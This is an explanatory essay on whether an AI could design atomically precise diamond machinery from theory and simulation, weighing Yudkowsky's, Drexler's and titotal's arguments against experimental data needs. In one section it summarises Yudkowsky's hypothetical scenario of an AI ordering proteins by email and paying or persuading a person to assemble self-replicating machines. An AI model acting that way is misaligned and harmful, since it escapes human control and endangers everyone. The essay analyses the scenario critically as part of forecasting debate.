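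A smooth run is also weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. In the combustion test, an earlier Orb model completed the full nanosecond without producing any water. That failure was obvious because hydrogen is well known to burn. If a model wrongly predicted that a new tool would not react, the simulation would look much the same, and a designer might believe the result and discard the tool. Mannan and colleagues also found that energy and force errors early in a simulation poorly predicted whether it would later break down.

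Active learning has a similar weakness when the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. If the model overestimates the barrier to an unwanted reaction, the simulation may never reach that reaction and so never trigger a DFT calculation for it. Researchers can partly address this by choosing some calculations without using the model, for example by moving the tool off target or pulling it away at an angle. They can also use DFT to check points along the predicted path even when the ensemble agrees.

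None of these checks detects DFT's own errors. If PBE predicts the wrong bond, every model trained on PBE is likely to predict it too, and a new PBE calculation will appear to confirm the prediction. Recalculating a few points with ωB97M-V or a multireference method could reveal the error, provided the method can handle a realistic piece of the surface. Otherwise, the error may go unnoticed until someone tries the reaction.

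## What an AI could learn from theory and existing data

An AI confined to a computer would still have the laws of quantum mechanics, the published literature, and as many simulations as its computing power allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could learn a great deal from these. Several physicists and chemists who run such simulations professionally disagree. The two sides disagree partly about how clever an AI could be and partly about which facts the theory and the literature contain.

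### Getting more from the same observations

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case through a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, transmitting 4,194,304 bits that form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years, and in between, people work out the physics of the place the pictures come from. The aliens sending them think so slowly that half a billion human years pass in three of their days. By then, the humans have reached the aliens' internet, solved their version of the protein-folding problem, and persuaded someone to mix proteins that assemble into tiny machines.

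The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even the best scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. In theory, one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking out one of a million equally likely explanations therefore takes at least 20 bits, and a single webcam image contains millions of bits.

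He acknowledges a second limit, which matters more for chemistry: a bit gives no information about something it is unrelated to. Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses, A and B, shows why:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose two approximate theories, A and B, make the same predictions for every molecule anyone has measured, but differ on whether a certain tool will release its carbon on diamond. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the existing data don't change the odds between A and B, however intelligent the AI analyzing them is.

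The same quantum mechanics governs a diamond surface and a molecule in a flask, so measurements on one provide some information about the other. How much they provide differs from one unknown to the next. A critic replying to one of titotal's posts was too pessimistic in comparing the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought would not reveal.

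The story's most famous claim is that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) replies to it. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Relativity changes that distance by less than one part in a billion, or around a tenth of the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would consider the theory, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. That claim is defensible, but someone building a machine needs to know which hypothesis is correct.

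His story also depends on new observations. After ten years of study, two main theories of the first picture survive, and the first 128 bits of the second picture rule one of them out. The third picture forces a major change to the other. Later, the humans read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. The story is a good argument that an AI could find much more in the chemical literature than chemists have. Its humans also design tiny machines by simulation that seem to work on the first attempt, but he assumes this success without arguing for it separately.

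In 2022 Yudkowsky turned the story's ending into a scenario about AI. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make the corresponding proteins, then pays or persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. He called this a lower bound, meaning a real superintelligence might find something better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the general argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

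### Designing with wide margins

Drexler's argument requires much less of the AI. A scientist has to explain whatever exists in nature, but an engineer can choose a design whose behaviour is easy to predict. A bridge builder does not need to know the exact load at which a beam would fail, because they can use a beam several times stronger than necessary. Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for applying this method to machines that nobody can build yet.

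The method works well for positioning. *Nanosystems* proposes placing reactive molecules with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. For a tip held with stiffness s, the chance that thermal motion carries it more than halfway to a neighbouring site at distance d is less than

exp(−s d² / 8kT)

Hydrogen atoms on diamond's (001) face are about 0.25 nanometres apart. If a tool tip is held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the chance that thermal motion moves it more than halfway to the neighbouring atom is at most about six in a billion. At 20 newtons per metre, the upper limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the designer aims for 20 and the real stiffness is 30% lower, the limit is still about one in 300 billion, so a fairly rough estimate of the stiffness is good enough.

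Drexler argued in 1981 that designing a protein to fold predictably should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds. In 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold 2, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature. Its measured structure matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms. Drexler was right that design would come first. However, the program that designed Top7 had been tuned on structures from the Protein Data Bank, so Top7 shows that design can succeed with incomplete theory when measurements are plentiful.

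Margins protect only against failures the designer has considered. In the silicon experiments, for example, a tool that reliably removed one atom sometimes knocked another loose. An AI that searches through many designs faces a further problem, because the search favours designs that the calculation gets wrong.

A calculated margin that is safe for a single design is not safe for the best candidate from a very large search. Suppose none of a million candidate tools has any real margin between the wanted reaction and an unwanted one. If the errors in their calculated margins are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 kcal/mol, the best candidate will appear to have a margin of about 15 kcal/mol. This would pass the 11.2 kcal/mol test proposed in an earlier section for a cautious designer. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because some real candidates would be good and similar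 designs tend to share the same errors. The AI could also eliminate many of the false candidates by recalculating the best ones with a different method.

### Go and simulated chemistry

Yudkowsky also points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Neither program studied any human games. Perhaps an AI could similarly generate its own data for chemistry by simulating millions of reactions.

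Simulating molecules differs from playing Go in two important ways, the first of which is speed. titotal notes that a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute, while a good quantum-chemical simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Learned potentials have since narrowed this gap considerably, and Meta's OMol25 shows that a large company can produce over a hundred million DFT calculations.

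The second difference, which is harder to remove, is that a chemistry simulator has to use an approximation of the rules. A program can apply the rules of Go perfectly, so a position that wins in a self-play game would also win on a real board, and every game provides a correct example. The rules of chemistry are known too, but nobody can apply them exactly to a tool and a surface.

A model trained on simulated results learns the approximation's errors too, as learned potentials do with DFT. More examples do not help, because the program makes the same error every time it repeats a calculation. If a Go program slightly miscounted the score in one kind of position, then after a billion games it would play very well by the wrong rules, and none of those games would reveal the mistake. It would probably steer towards the faulty positions, because the miscount would make them easier to win.

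Researchers can find some errors without an experiment by comparing two methods, but they cannot always tell which one is wrong, as with coupled cluster and Monte Carlo. Simulated data are still useful where someone has checked the approximation against something more reliable. An AI could therefore learn chemistry through self-play, but its results would need to be checked against a source outside its own simulations.

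### titotal's case and the replies

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) is the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. He tells readers to forget the idea that better theory will make experiments unnecessary, because the equations are too hard to solve exactly and good approximations become expensive for large systems. He expected machine learning to speed up some calculations and to help with tasks such as sharpening a microscope tip.

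His other argument is that experiments run into problems nobody foresees. Theorists had spent years choosing the best tool for putting carbon on diamond, but the Nottingham group could not image the surface well enough to try one. titotal adds the example of a careless colleague who has been contaminating the samples. People also have to order parts, wait for deliveries, prepare samples and repair equipment. He guessed that "at the current rate of research", a Drexler-style factory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

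People who work on mechanosynthesis have made similar arguments in online discussions of titotal's posts. One, at a company trying to build mechanosynthesis tools, said that simulations had often failed to match its experiments, so the company chose reactions with large energy differences and relied on laboratory tests instead of simulation. This combines Drexler's method with frequent testing. The same person wrongly claimed that DFT ignores exchange and correlation altogether, when it uses functionals to approximate them.

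A contributor to *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, who designs new arrangements of atoms professionally, doubted that lack of intelligence was the only obstacle to making an assembler from a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. They pointed to the steep energy changes involved in moving single atoms and to how quickly the Schrödinger equation becomes harder to solve as systems grow. The scaling problem applies to exact solutions, which a designer using wide margins often does not need.

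Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to titotal that the post had answered the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably take a very long time, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. His complaint is fair when applied to the 60-year figure, because titotal had explicitly assumed that no intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI itself) would happen in the near term.

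titotal then addressed the faster case. He thought experiments would still be the bottleneck, because an AI that employed people would have to work at their pace, and one that wanted to avoid this would first need people to build it an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo answered that people following an AI's instructions would work faster than usual, and that the laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Neither had much evidence for these times.

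They also gave probabilities, which both described as guesses. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle, and titotal gave between 0 and 10%. Both thought it at least 95% likely that some material would allow self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that some kind of very powerful nanofactory would appear, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. He could not decide whether the main constraint would be computing power or experimental data to correct the simulations.

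Both men therefore expected some data to come from experiments. Their exchange gives little support to the strongest claim, that an AI could design a working diamond-like machine without any new measurements, but it doesn't settle how far intelligence could reduce the number of measurements needed.

The 2026 silicon results undermine two of titotal's reasons for his forecast, though they don't refute the forecast itself, which was about complete factories. He described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead", although the Canadian Bank Note Company had bought Nanofactory Corporation six years earlier. He also wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but less than three years later Cowie and colleagues reported placing a pair on silicon in 184 of 197 attempts. The "current rate" in his estimate was therefore too low, and his figure of 60 years now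 looks like a poor guide, though nobody can calculate a better one from a few hundred reactions.

Part of titotal's case still holds. Nobody appears to have placed carbon on diamond this way, and CBN's carbon patterns are one layer thick. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that still seems to be true. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* concludes that the results bring machines once considered infeasible closer, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how far off they are. Supporters of the technology have a worse forecasting record than titotal. In 1995 Drexler suggested that molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

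### Four kinds of unknown

The unknowns about these machines differ in what it would take to resolve them, and an AI has a large advantage over people with some and almost none with others. Both sides often treat them all as one problem, but it helps to sort them by what resolving them would take.

Some answers can already be calculated. In 2004 theorists used DFT to calculate what would happen if two of their carbon-placing tools met. According to titotal's description, the tips would fuse if they met head-on, and one tool could strip hydrogen from the side of another. Either event would ruin a tool. A designer could learn this without building anything, then keep the tools apart or cap each tip until it was needed. CBN does both by spreading its molecules thinly and protecting them with iodine. An AI could run many more such checks than people have had time for.

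Other answers need better methods or more computing. For example, present methods can't determine whether CBN's germanium tool keeps or releases its carbon on silicon, because the calculated energies of the competing bonds are too close. The computing required for CCSD(T) grows as the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a billion times more computing allows a molecule only about 19 times as large. That would still be very useful, because it would raise the limit from about 25 atoms to nearly 500, enough for a tool and a patch of surface. For an exact method that needs twice as much computing for every extra electron, the same increase would add only 30 electrons.

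Better algorithms could change these figures. Decades of research haven't found an accurate method that needs little computation, but one may still exist. Learned functionals and neural wavefunctions are recent, and no known physical law rules out a much better method for cold, regular carbon solids. Yudkowsky's confidence in superhuman insight is most plausible here.

A third group consists of facts that someone has recorded but nobody has recognised or connected. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described fish oil's effects on the blood, and a separate set described related blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Mechanosynthesis probably has similar cases. Microscopists have been imaging diamond since the 1990s, but Sung's team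 matched spots in such images to nine kinds of defect only in 2024. An AI could search the older images for the same shapes and estimate how often each defect occurs with different preparations.

This would be valuable, but the supply of old images is limited. An AI can reinterpret an image only if someone published it or will share it, and CBN has not released the data behind its June experiments. Every archive also lacked some results until recently. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* says that even its simplest movements, straight up and down, produced arrangements of carbon and silicon that nobody had reported before. An AI reading the literature in 2025 could not have found these arrangements there, though it might have calculated that they were possible.

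The remaining unknowns are facts about particular equipment, contamination and defects. No theory includes them, because they depend on the history of one sample in one machine as well as on physical law. For example, in a vacuum chamber at 10⁻¹⁰ millibars and room temperature, the kinetic theory of gases predicts that a gas molecule will strike a given surface atom every few hours, and a terrace 30 nanometres across every few seconds. The predicted rate is accurate, but which atom is hit next and whether the molecule sticks depend on details that nobody has measured.

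An AI could deal with many such facts by taking an image before each step, avoiding damaged areas, and replacing bad tools, as CBN's operators already do. It could also choose designs that tolerate common defects. With logs from many machines, it might learn which faults are likely and prepare for them. All these approaches need information from the machine during the work, so an AI using them would not be designing everything in advance and getting it right the first time.

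It is not always clear which group an unknown belongs to. Cowie and colleagues could not explain the features left by eleven of their failed carbon placements. These features might be ordinary products that nobody thought to calculate, or they might come from an impurity or a damaged tool. A calculation can show that a certain product would give such an image, but not that the product formed in a particular attempt, so finding the right explanation may take another experiment.

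Most questions about which reactions can work in principle belong to the first two groups, and on those questions Drexler and Yudkowsky have a good case that an AI could go far beyond what people have done. titotal's case is much stronger for the step from a design to a first working machine, where facts about the equipment matter. His critics can reply that human engineers have the same difficulty with every new machine and usually overcome it. Engineers do usually overcome it, but they do so by testing and repairing prototypes.

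### Starting with proteins

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI would work around the shortage of data on diamond by starting with proteins. It would design protein machines first, use those to build something stiffer, and repeat until it could make diamond-like parts. Proteins are the best-documented molecular machines, companies will make them to order, and modern programs can design new ones that fold as intended. Drexler also proposed beginning with proteins.

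The first stage is the most plausible. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to object that even a superintelligence might not be able to solve protein folding, and that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2. This is a fair point against people who confuse hard problems with impossible ones. But AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures and natural sequences, so its success shows what an AI can do with a large archive of relevant data.

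Data are scarcer for proteins that have to work together as a positioning device. The ribosome and many enzymes are useful examples, but the AI would need moving parts and a way to control them for a new task. Most archived structures show proteins at rest. The co-folding tests also showed that predictions are much less reliable for unfamiliar combinations of proteins and small molecules. Still, a laboratory can make and test thousands of protein variants fairly cheaply, and some of the needed parts may already exist in nature.

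Stiffness is also a problem. titotal asks why anyone would use a "wiggly" biological machine to hold a tool when a computer-controlled tip could do it. The stiffness of protein as a material (its Young's modulus) is a few gigapascals, compared with about 1,000 for diamond. A simple beam calculation, assuming 2 gigapascals, gives a protein arm 10 nanometres long and 5 nanometres thick a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per metre at its tip. At room temperature, the tip would wander by about 0.12 nanometres, and more than a quarter of the time it would be closer to a neighbouring hydrogen atom on diamond than to its target. The tip of a diamond arm the same size would wander by 0.005 nanometres.

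Enzymes avoid this difficulty by wrapping around the molecules they work on, so they need no long arm. A designed protein might grip the edge of a growing crystal in the same way. But in a reply to titotal's post, a commenter called Muireall pointed out that giving up stiffness means giving up much of the reason for wanting diamond-like machinery. Parts would drift into place, steps would sometimes fail, and the system would need to repair itself, as cells do.

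The lack of data affects this route most directly when a protein machine has to make its first piece of stiff covalent solid. The two-carbon radical that CBN uses would not survive in water long enough to be useful. By standard bond energies, a radical of this type releases about 14 kcal/mol when it takes a hydrogen atom from water and over 30 kcal/mol when it takes one from a typical carbon atom in a protein, so it would also react with the machine holding it. Some natural enzymes handle carbon radicals by shielding them inside a pocket, but those radicals are much less reactive.

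The AI could look for gentler chemistry. Diatoms, a kind of algae, build silica shells in water, and in 2016 Frances Arnold's group evolved a natural protein into an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon. Both are evidence that proteins can make things other than protein. But silica shells are mostly disordered, and the enzyme makes small molecules, not crystals. No known organism makes diamond, so neither the sequence collections nor the Protein Data Bank contains an enzyme known to add carbon to a diamond surface.

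Alternatively, the protein machines could build parts that work in a dry environment or a vacuum. The AI would need to know how those parts behave once the water is gone, which surfaces they leave exposed, and what reacts with what. The same kind of data on reaction outcomes and failures is missing for diamond today. Starting with proteins would delay the problem and might provide better instruments for studying it, including large numbers of tiny machines that could each test a reaction, but the measurements would still have to be made.

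The machines Yudkowsky describes may not need to be made of diamond. In a comment under titotal's post in November 2023, he wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically. The new phrase is less precise, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. He seems to mean a machine whose parts are joined by strong bonds in places where proteins rely on weak attractions. This allows more materials, which makes it more likely that one would work. It also makes the existing data harder to apply, because there are no measurements to consult for a material that nobody has chosen yet.

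## How many new experiments would be needed

The Protein Data Bank took half a century to reach 250,000 structures. Positional chemistry would need far fewer or far more measurements than that, depending on the purpose. A few dozen attempts can show what a tool does at one kind of site, and a few thousand calculations can correct a general-purpose model for one material. But showing that a step fails less than once in a million times takes about three million attempts.

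### Finding out what a tool does

Supporters of molecular manufacturing have long argued that it would need only a few reactions. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* claims that "a basic set of a few reliable deposition reactions" should be enough to build solid diamond, if the tool's movements allow for edges and other irregular places. In 2007 Freitas and Merkle proposed a minimal set of nine tools containing only carbon, hydrogen and germanium, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*.

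Nobody appears to have tried the nine tools on diamond, but their number allows a rough estimate of the experiments needed. If experimenters tested each tool at ten kinds of site, such as a flat terrace, a step edge and the edge of a missing pair, with five combinations of aim and temperature at each, they would have 450 combinations to test. Twenty attempts at each would come to 9,000, about 4% of the number of entries in the Protein Data Bank.

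Twenty attempts are enough to sort good tools from poor ones. If 19 succeed, the true success rate probably lies between 76% and 99%, well above the 54% that CBN's germanium tool managed on bare silicon. Side reactions are easier to miss. One that happens a fraction p of the time appears at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a side reaction with a 5% chance, this is 64% in 20 attempts. It takes 59 attempts to reach 95%.

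Experimenters can sometimes learn the main rule quickly. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Moriarty (2026) describes how his group built a cluster of three copper atoms by lowering a copper-covered tip towards a single atom. When the tip was directly above the atom, they only pushed it sideways, but when the tip was slightly to one side, a second atom left the tip and joined the first. However, the tip rarely deposited one atom at a time reliably, and it often released a clump.

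### Correcting a model

Most of the evidence on small datasets comes from machine-learned potentials, which researchers can fine-tune with extra DFT calculations. In *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) fine-tuned five universal models for seven materials. Ten calculations per material were too few. Two hundred worked for some materials, and 2,000 worked for nearly all, usually bringing the force error below 0.05 eV per ångström.

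One test examined the energy barrier a sulphur atom must cross to jump into a neighbouring vacancy in a sheet of molybdenum disulphide. Fine-tuning a MACE model on 200 calculations cut its average force error from 0.510 to 0.039 eV per ångström, but its energy profile for the jump was still wrong. Fine-tuning on 2,000 calculations corrected the profile. The average error was misleading because atoms spend nearly all their time vibrating in place, so the few arrangements near the top of the barrier hardly affect it.

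Near-duplicate examples also helped less than varied ones. When Hänseroth and Dreßler used every frame of a simulation instead of spaced-out frames, the models needed over 4,000 frames to reproduce the jump reliably.

It is less clear how much the original training saves. *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made forces 5 to 15 times more accurate. But Hänseroth and Dreßler found that two of the three model types they trained from scratch on the same calculations did as well or slightly better. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews a study in which fine-tuning did better, with an error of 3.9 meV per atom compared with 10.6 for training from scratch. Both approaches therefore seem to need calculations on the reaction of interest.

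All these corrections bring a model closer to DFT, which has errors of its own. In 2023 Michael Chen and colleagues corrected a model of liquid water to coupled-cluster accuracy with no more than 200 energies. In 2019 Justin Smith and colleagues used about 500,000 for a broader model of organic molecules. A tool and a patch of diamond are closer to the water case because together they form one narrow system, although stretched bonds and radicals are harder to calculate than water.

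Measurements can correct a model too. In 2024 Sebastien Röcken and Julija Zavadlav trained a potential for titanium on DFT calculations together with measured stiffnesses and atomic spacings, which corrected some of DFT's errors. For positional reactions, the most useful measurement may be a simple count of outcomes. If heat decides between two outcomes that are otherwise alike, then

N₁ / N₂ = exp(ΔE / kT)

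where N₁ and N₂ are the counts and ΔE is the difference between the two barriers. Suppose a tool gives one product 90 times and the other 10 times at 77 K. The difference is then kT × ln(9), or 0.015 eV, with an uncertainty of about 0.004 eV. That is a tenth of chemical accuracy, from only a hundred attempts.

The method works only if both outcomes occur. CBN's carbon tool removed silicon in all 100 attempts at 77 K, which by this formula shows only that the margin was more than about 0.02 eV. To correct a model, experimenters should therefore include some reactions that they expect to produce both outcomes, even though nobody would use those reactions to build anything. The formula also does not apply at 4 K, where heat plays almost no part, and a moving tool changes the barriers as it pulls.

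### Proving that a step is reliable

If steps are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance that n steps all succeed is sⁿ. CBN's first carbon placement worked 93% of the time. At that rate, ten steps would all succeed 48% of the time, and a hundred steps 0.07%. An even chance of completing a hundred steps would require a success rate of 99.3% per step.

High success rates take many trials to establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

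| Failure rate per step | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 99% | 37% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 99.99% | 99% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 4.7 million.

CBN's carbon tool has the best record so far, with 163 silicon removals and no failures. This puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.8%, and a tool that failed that often would complete a hundred steps without a failure only 16% of the time. The 1.8% limit is generous because it pools 63 trials at 4 K with 100 at 77 K, which separately give limits of 4.8% and 3%. Some removals also knocked a second atom loose, and a builder might count those as failures.

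Experimenters can avoid millions of trials if they know what causes the failures. Suppose a step works whenever the tool is within 0.1 nanometres of its target, and thermal motion spreads the tool's position by 0.02 nanometres. The tool would then be too far away in about six of every ten million attempts. A few hundred deliberately misaimed trials could locate the 0.1-nanometre limit, and a separate measurement could give the spread. This uses microscope time much better than repeating perfectly aimed attempts, although it covers only failures caused by poor aim.

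A limit from repeated trials also applies only to the conditions tested. Moriarty's group used a tip to flip pairs of atoms on bare silicon hundreds of times. In the surface's usual arrangement, they could never flip one pair without also disturbing a neighbour, and how readily a pair flipped depended on its distance from a defect. The shape of the tip's end could also make some operations impossible. Three million successes on a clean terrace would therefore be weak evidence that the same operation would work on the first attempt beside a missing atom.

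### Inspection and repair

A builder who checks each step does not need such low failure rates. CBN's operators already take an image after every approach, so they can usually see a failure before continuing. The simplest response is to discard the structure and start again. On average, completing n steps in a row then takes

(1 − sⁿ) / [sⁿ(1 − s)]

steps, including the wasted ones. With s at 93%, a structure of 100 steps would take about 20,000. Ten separate pieces of ten steps each would take only about 150 in total, because each failure would spoil only one piece. Someone would still have to join the pieces, and CBN has not reported joining any.

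Repair avoids the waste. If steps fail at a rate f, inspection catches a fraction d of the failures, and repair fixes a fraction r of those caught, the rate of lasting failures is

f × (1 − dr)

For example, if f is 7%, d is 99% and r is 90%, the rate falls to 0.8%. A hundred steps would then succeed 46% of the time instead of 0.07%.

Cowie and colleagues reported 24 failures in CBN's 351 attempts. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surrounding surface. In 2017, Huff's group and another led by Niko Pavliček showed that a tip can put such an atom back. This is hard to do, and Moriarty writes that his group had tried without success. If CBN could repair all nine failures this way, the failure rate would fall from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the chance of ten successes in a row would rise from 49% to 65%. Most of the other failures left features that nobody can yet explain, so nobody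 knows how to repair them.

Inspection becomes less useful as a structure grows taller, because this kind of microscope mainly detects the top atoms and each new layer hides the one below. Inspection also depends on recognising the product from its image. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) notes that automated systems will need a larger catalogue of simulated images as experimenters use more kinds of molecules.

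### How fast microscopes work now

According to the roadmap, the fundamental problem of building with a tip is that fabrication takes a long time and needs expert operators. Much of that time goes into repairing the tip.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave this job to AI agents, language models that could operate an STM through software. After some training by a human expert, one agent restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without help. Another agent, using a different language model, took 116 minutes on a microscope with a jammed positioning motor, which a person had told it about. This second agent applied the same voltage pulse twice, making the tip worse the first time and sharpening it the second.

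If a tip needed one such repair a day, the microscope would lose only 5–8% of its time. But another run failed after 222 minutes because every area the agent could reach was dirty. A person turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes. In another test, the researchers bent a tip without telling the agent. It detected a problem and eventually stopped, but did not identify the cause. The human operator could not get a good image with the bent tip either.

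Automated systems can also move molecules. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used software to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The software found the molecules in each image, planned their paths, and chose the voltage, current and speed for each move. The team had to retrain it for a new tip, and a person repaired the tip when the moves began to fail. In an earlier test, the software accepted any position within 0.3 nanometres of the target, a tolerance larger than the distance between neighbouring hydrogen atoms on diamond.

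A decade ago, Floris Kalff and colleagues built an atomic memory with many thousands of automated moves, so long runs are possible on a suitable surface. Making strong bonds is harder than sliding atoms across metal, and it can change the tip. CBN avoids much of this problem by moving to a fresh molecule after each reaction. If usable molecules are 100 nanometres apart, a scan area of 10 by 7 micrometres would hold about 7,000 of them.

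CBN's preparation is still slow. Barrera and colleagues heat each silicon sample at 650 °C for several hours to drive off gas, then at 1,200 °C for at least five minutes, and let it cool for at least 20 minutes. They warm the source of tool molecules for at least half an hour, briefly reheat the sample, and deposit the molecules onto it for five minutes. The sample then has to cool to 4.4 K in the microscope. Software already controls probe heating and pauses it if the vacuum worsens.

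Robots that do ordinary chemistry are much faster than a microscope with one probe, because they can keep many vessels going at once while the microscope has to carry out its reactions one after another. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues reported that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. In 2018 chemists at Pfizer described a system that passed more than 1,500 small reactions a day through a tube.

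### A thousand reactions and a million

CBN has not published how long one reaction takes, but the time can be estimated from its procedure. In the hydrogen removal that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the operators needed four approaches and about seven images. At three minutes an image, plus some time for alignment, a reaction would take about half an hour. The table's first row assumes this speed and a microscope that spends half its time on preparation and faults. The second row assumes that automation cuts a reaction to five minutes and keeps the microscope working 80% of the time, which nobody appears to have demonstrated for reactions of this kind.

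| Time per reaction | Reactions per day | A thousand | A million | A million with 100 microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 6 weeks | 114 years | 14 months |
| 5 minutes | 230 | 4 days | 12 years | 6 weeks |

The 9,000 attempts for the nine-tool set would take one microscope about a year at the slower speed, once someone had made the tools and learned to prepare diamond well enough. The three million trials for a one-in-a-million limit would take 100 microscopes between four months and three and a half years, for one tool under one set of conditions.

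Imaging takes most of the time in these estimates, so faster imaging would help. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025) describes software that fills in the detail of coarser images. Taking coarser images also shortens the tip's contact with the surface, which makes damage less likely. Using this software for inspection carries some risk, because software trained on simulated surfaces might make an unfamiliar product look like a familiar one.

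If a low-temperature microscope costs about a million dollars, a hundred would cost $100 million, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of replicating the Protein Data Bank. Comparing their results would also show whether a result depends on a particular microscope or sample. But a hundred microscopes with the same design and software could share faults, and the team would need enough people to handle jammed motors and dirty samples.

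Extra microscopes speed up separate tests much more than they speed up building one object, because each step in building has to wait for the one before. At five minutes a reaction, a part that needed a million steps in sequence would still take 12 years, unless the microscopes could make pieces separately and something could join them.
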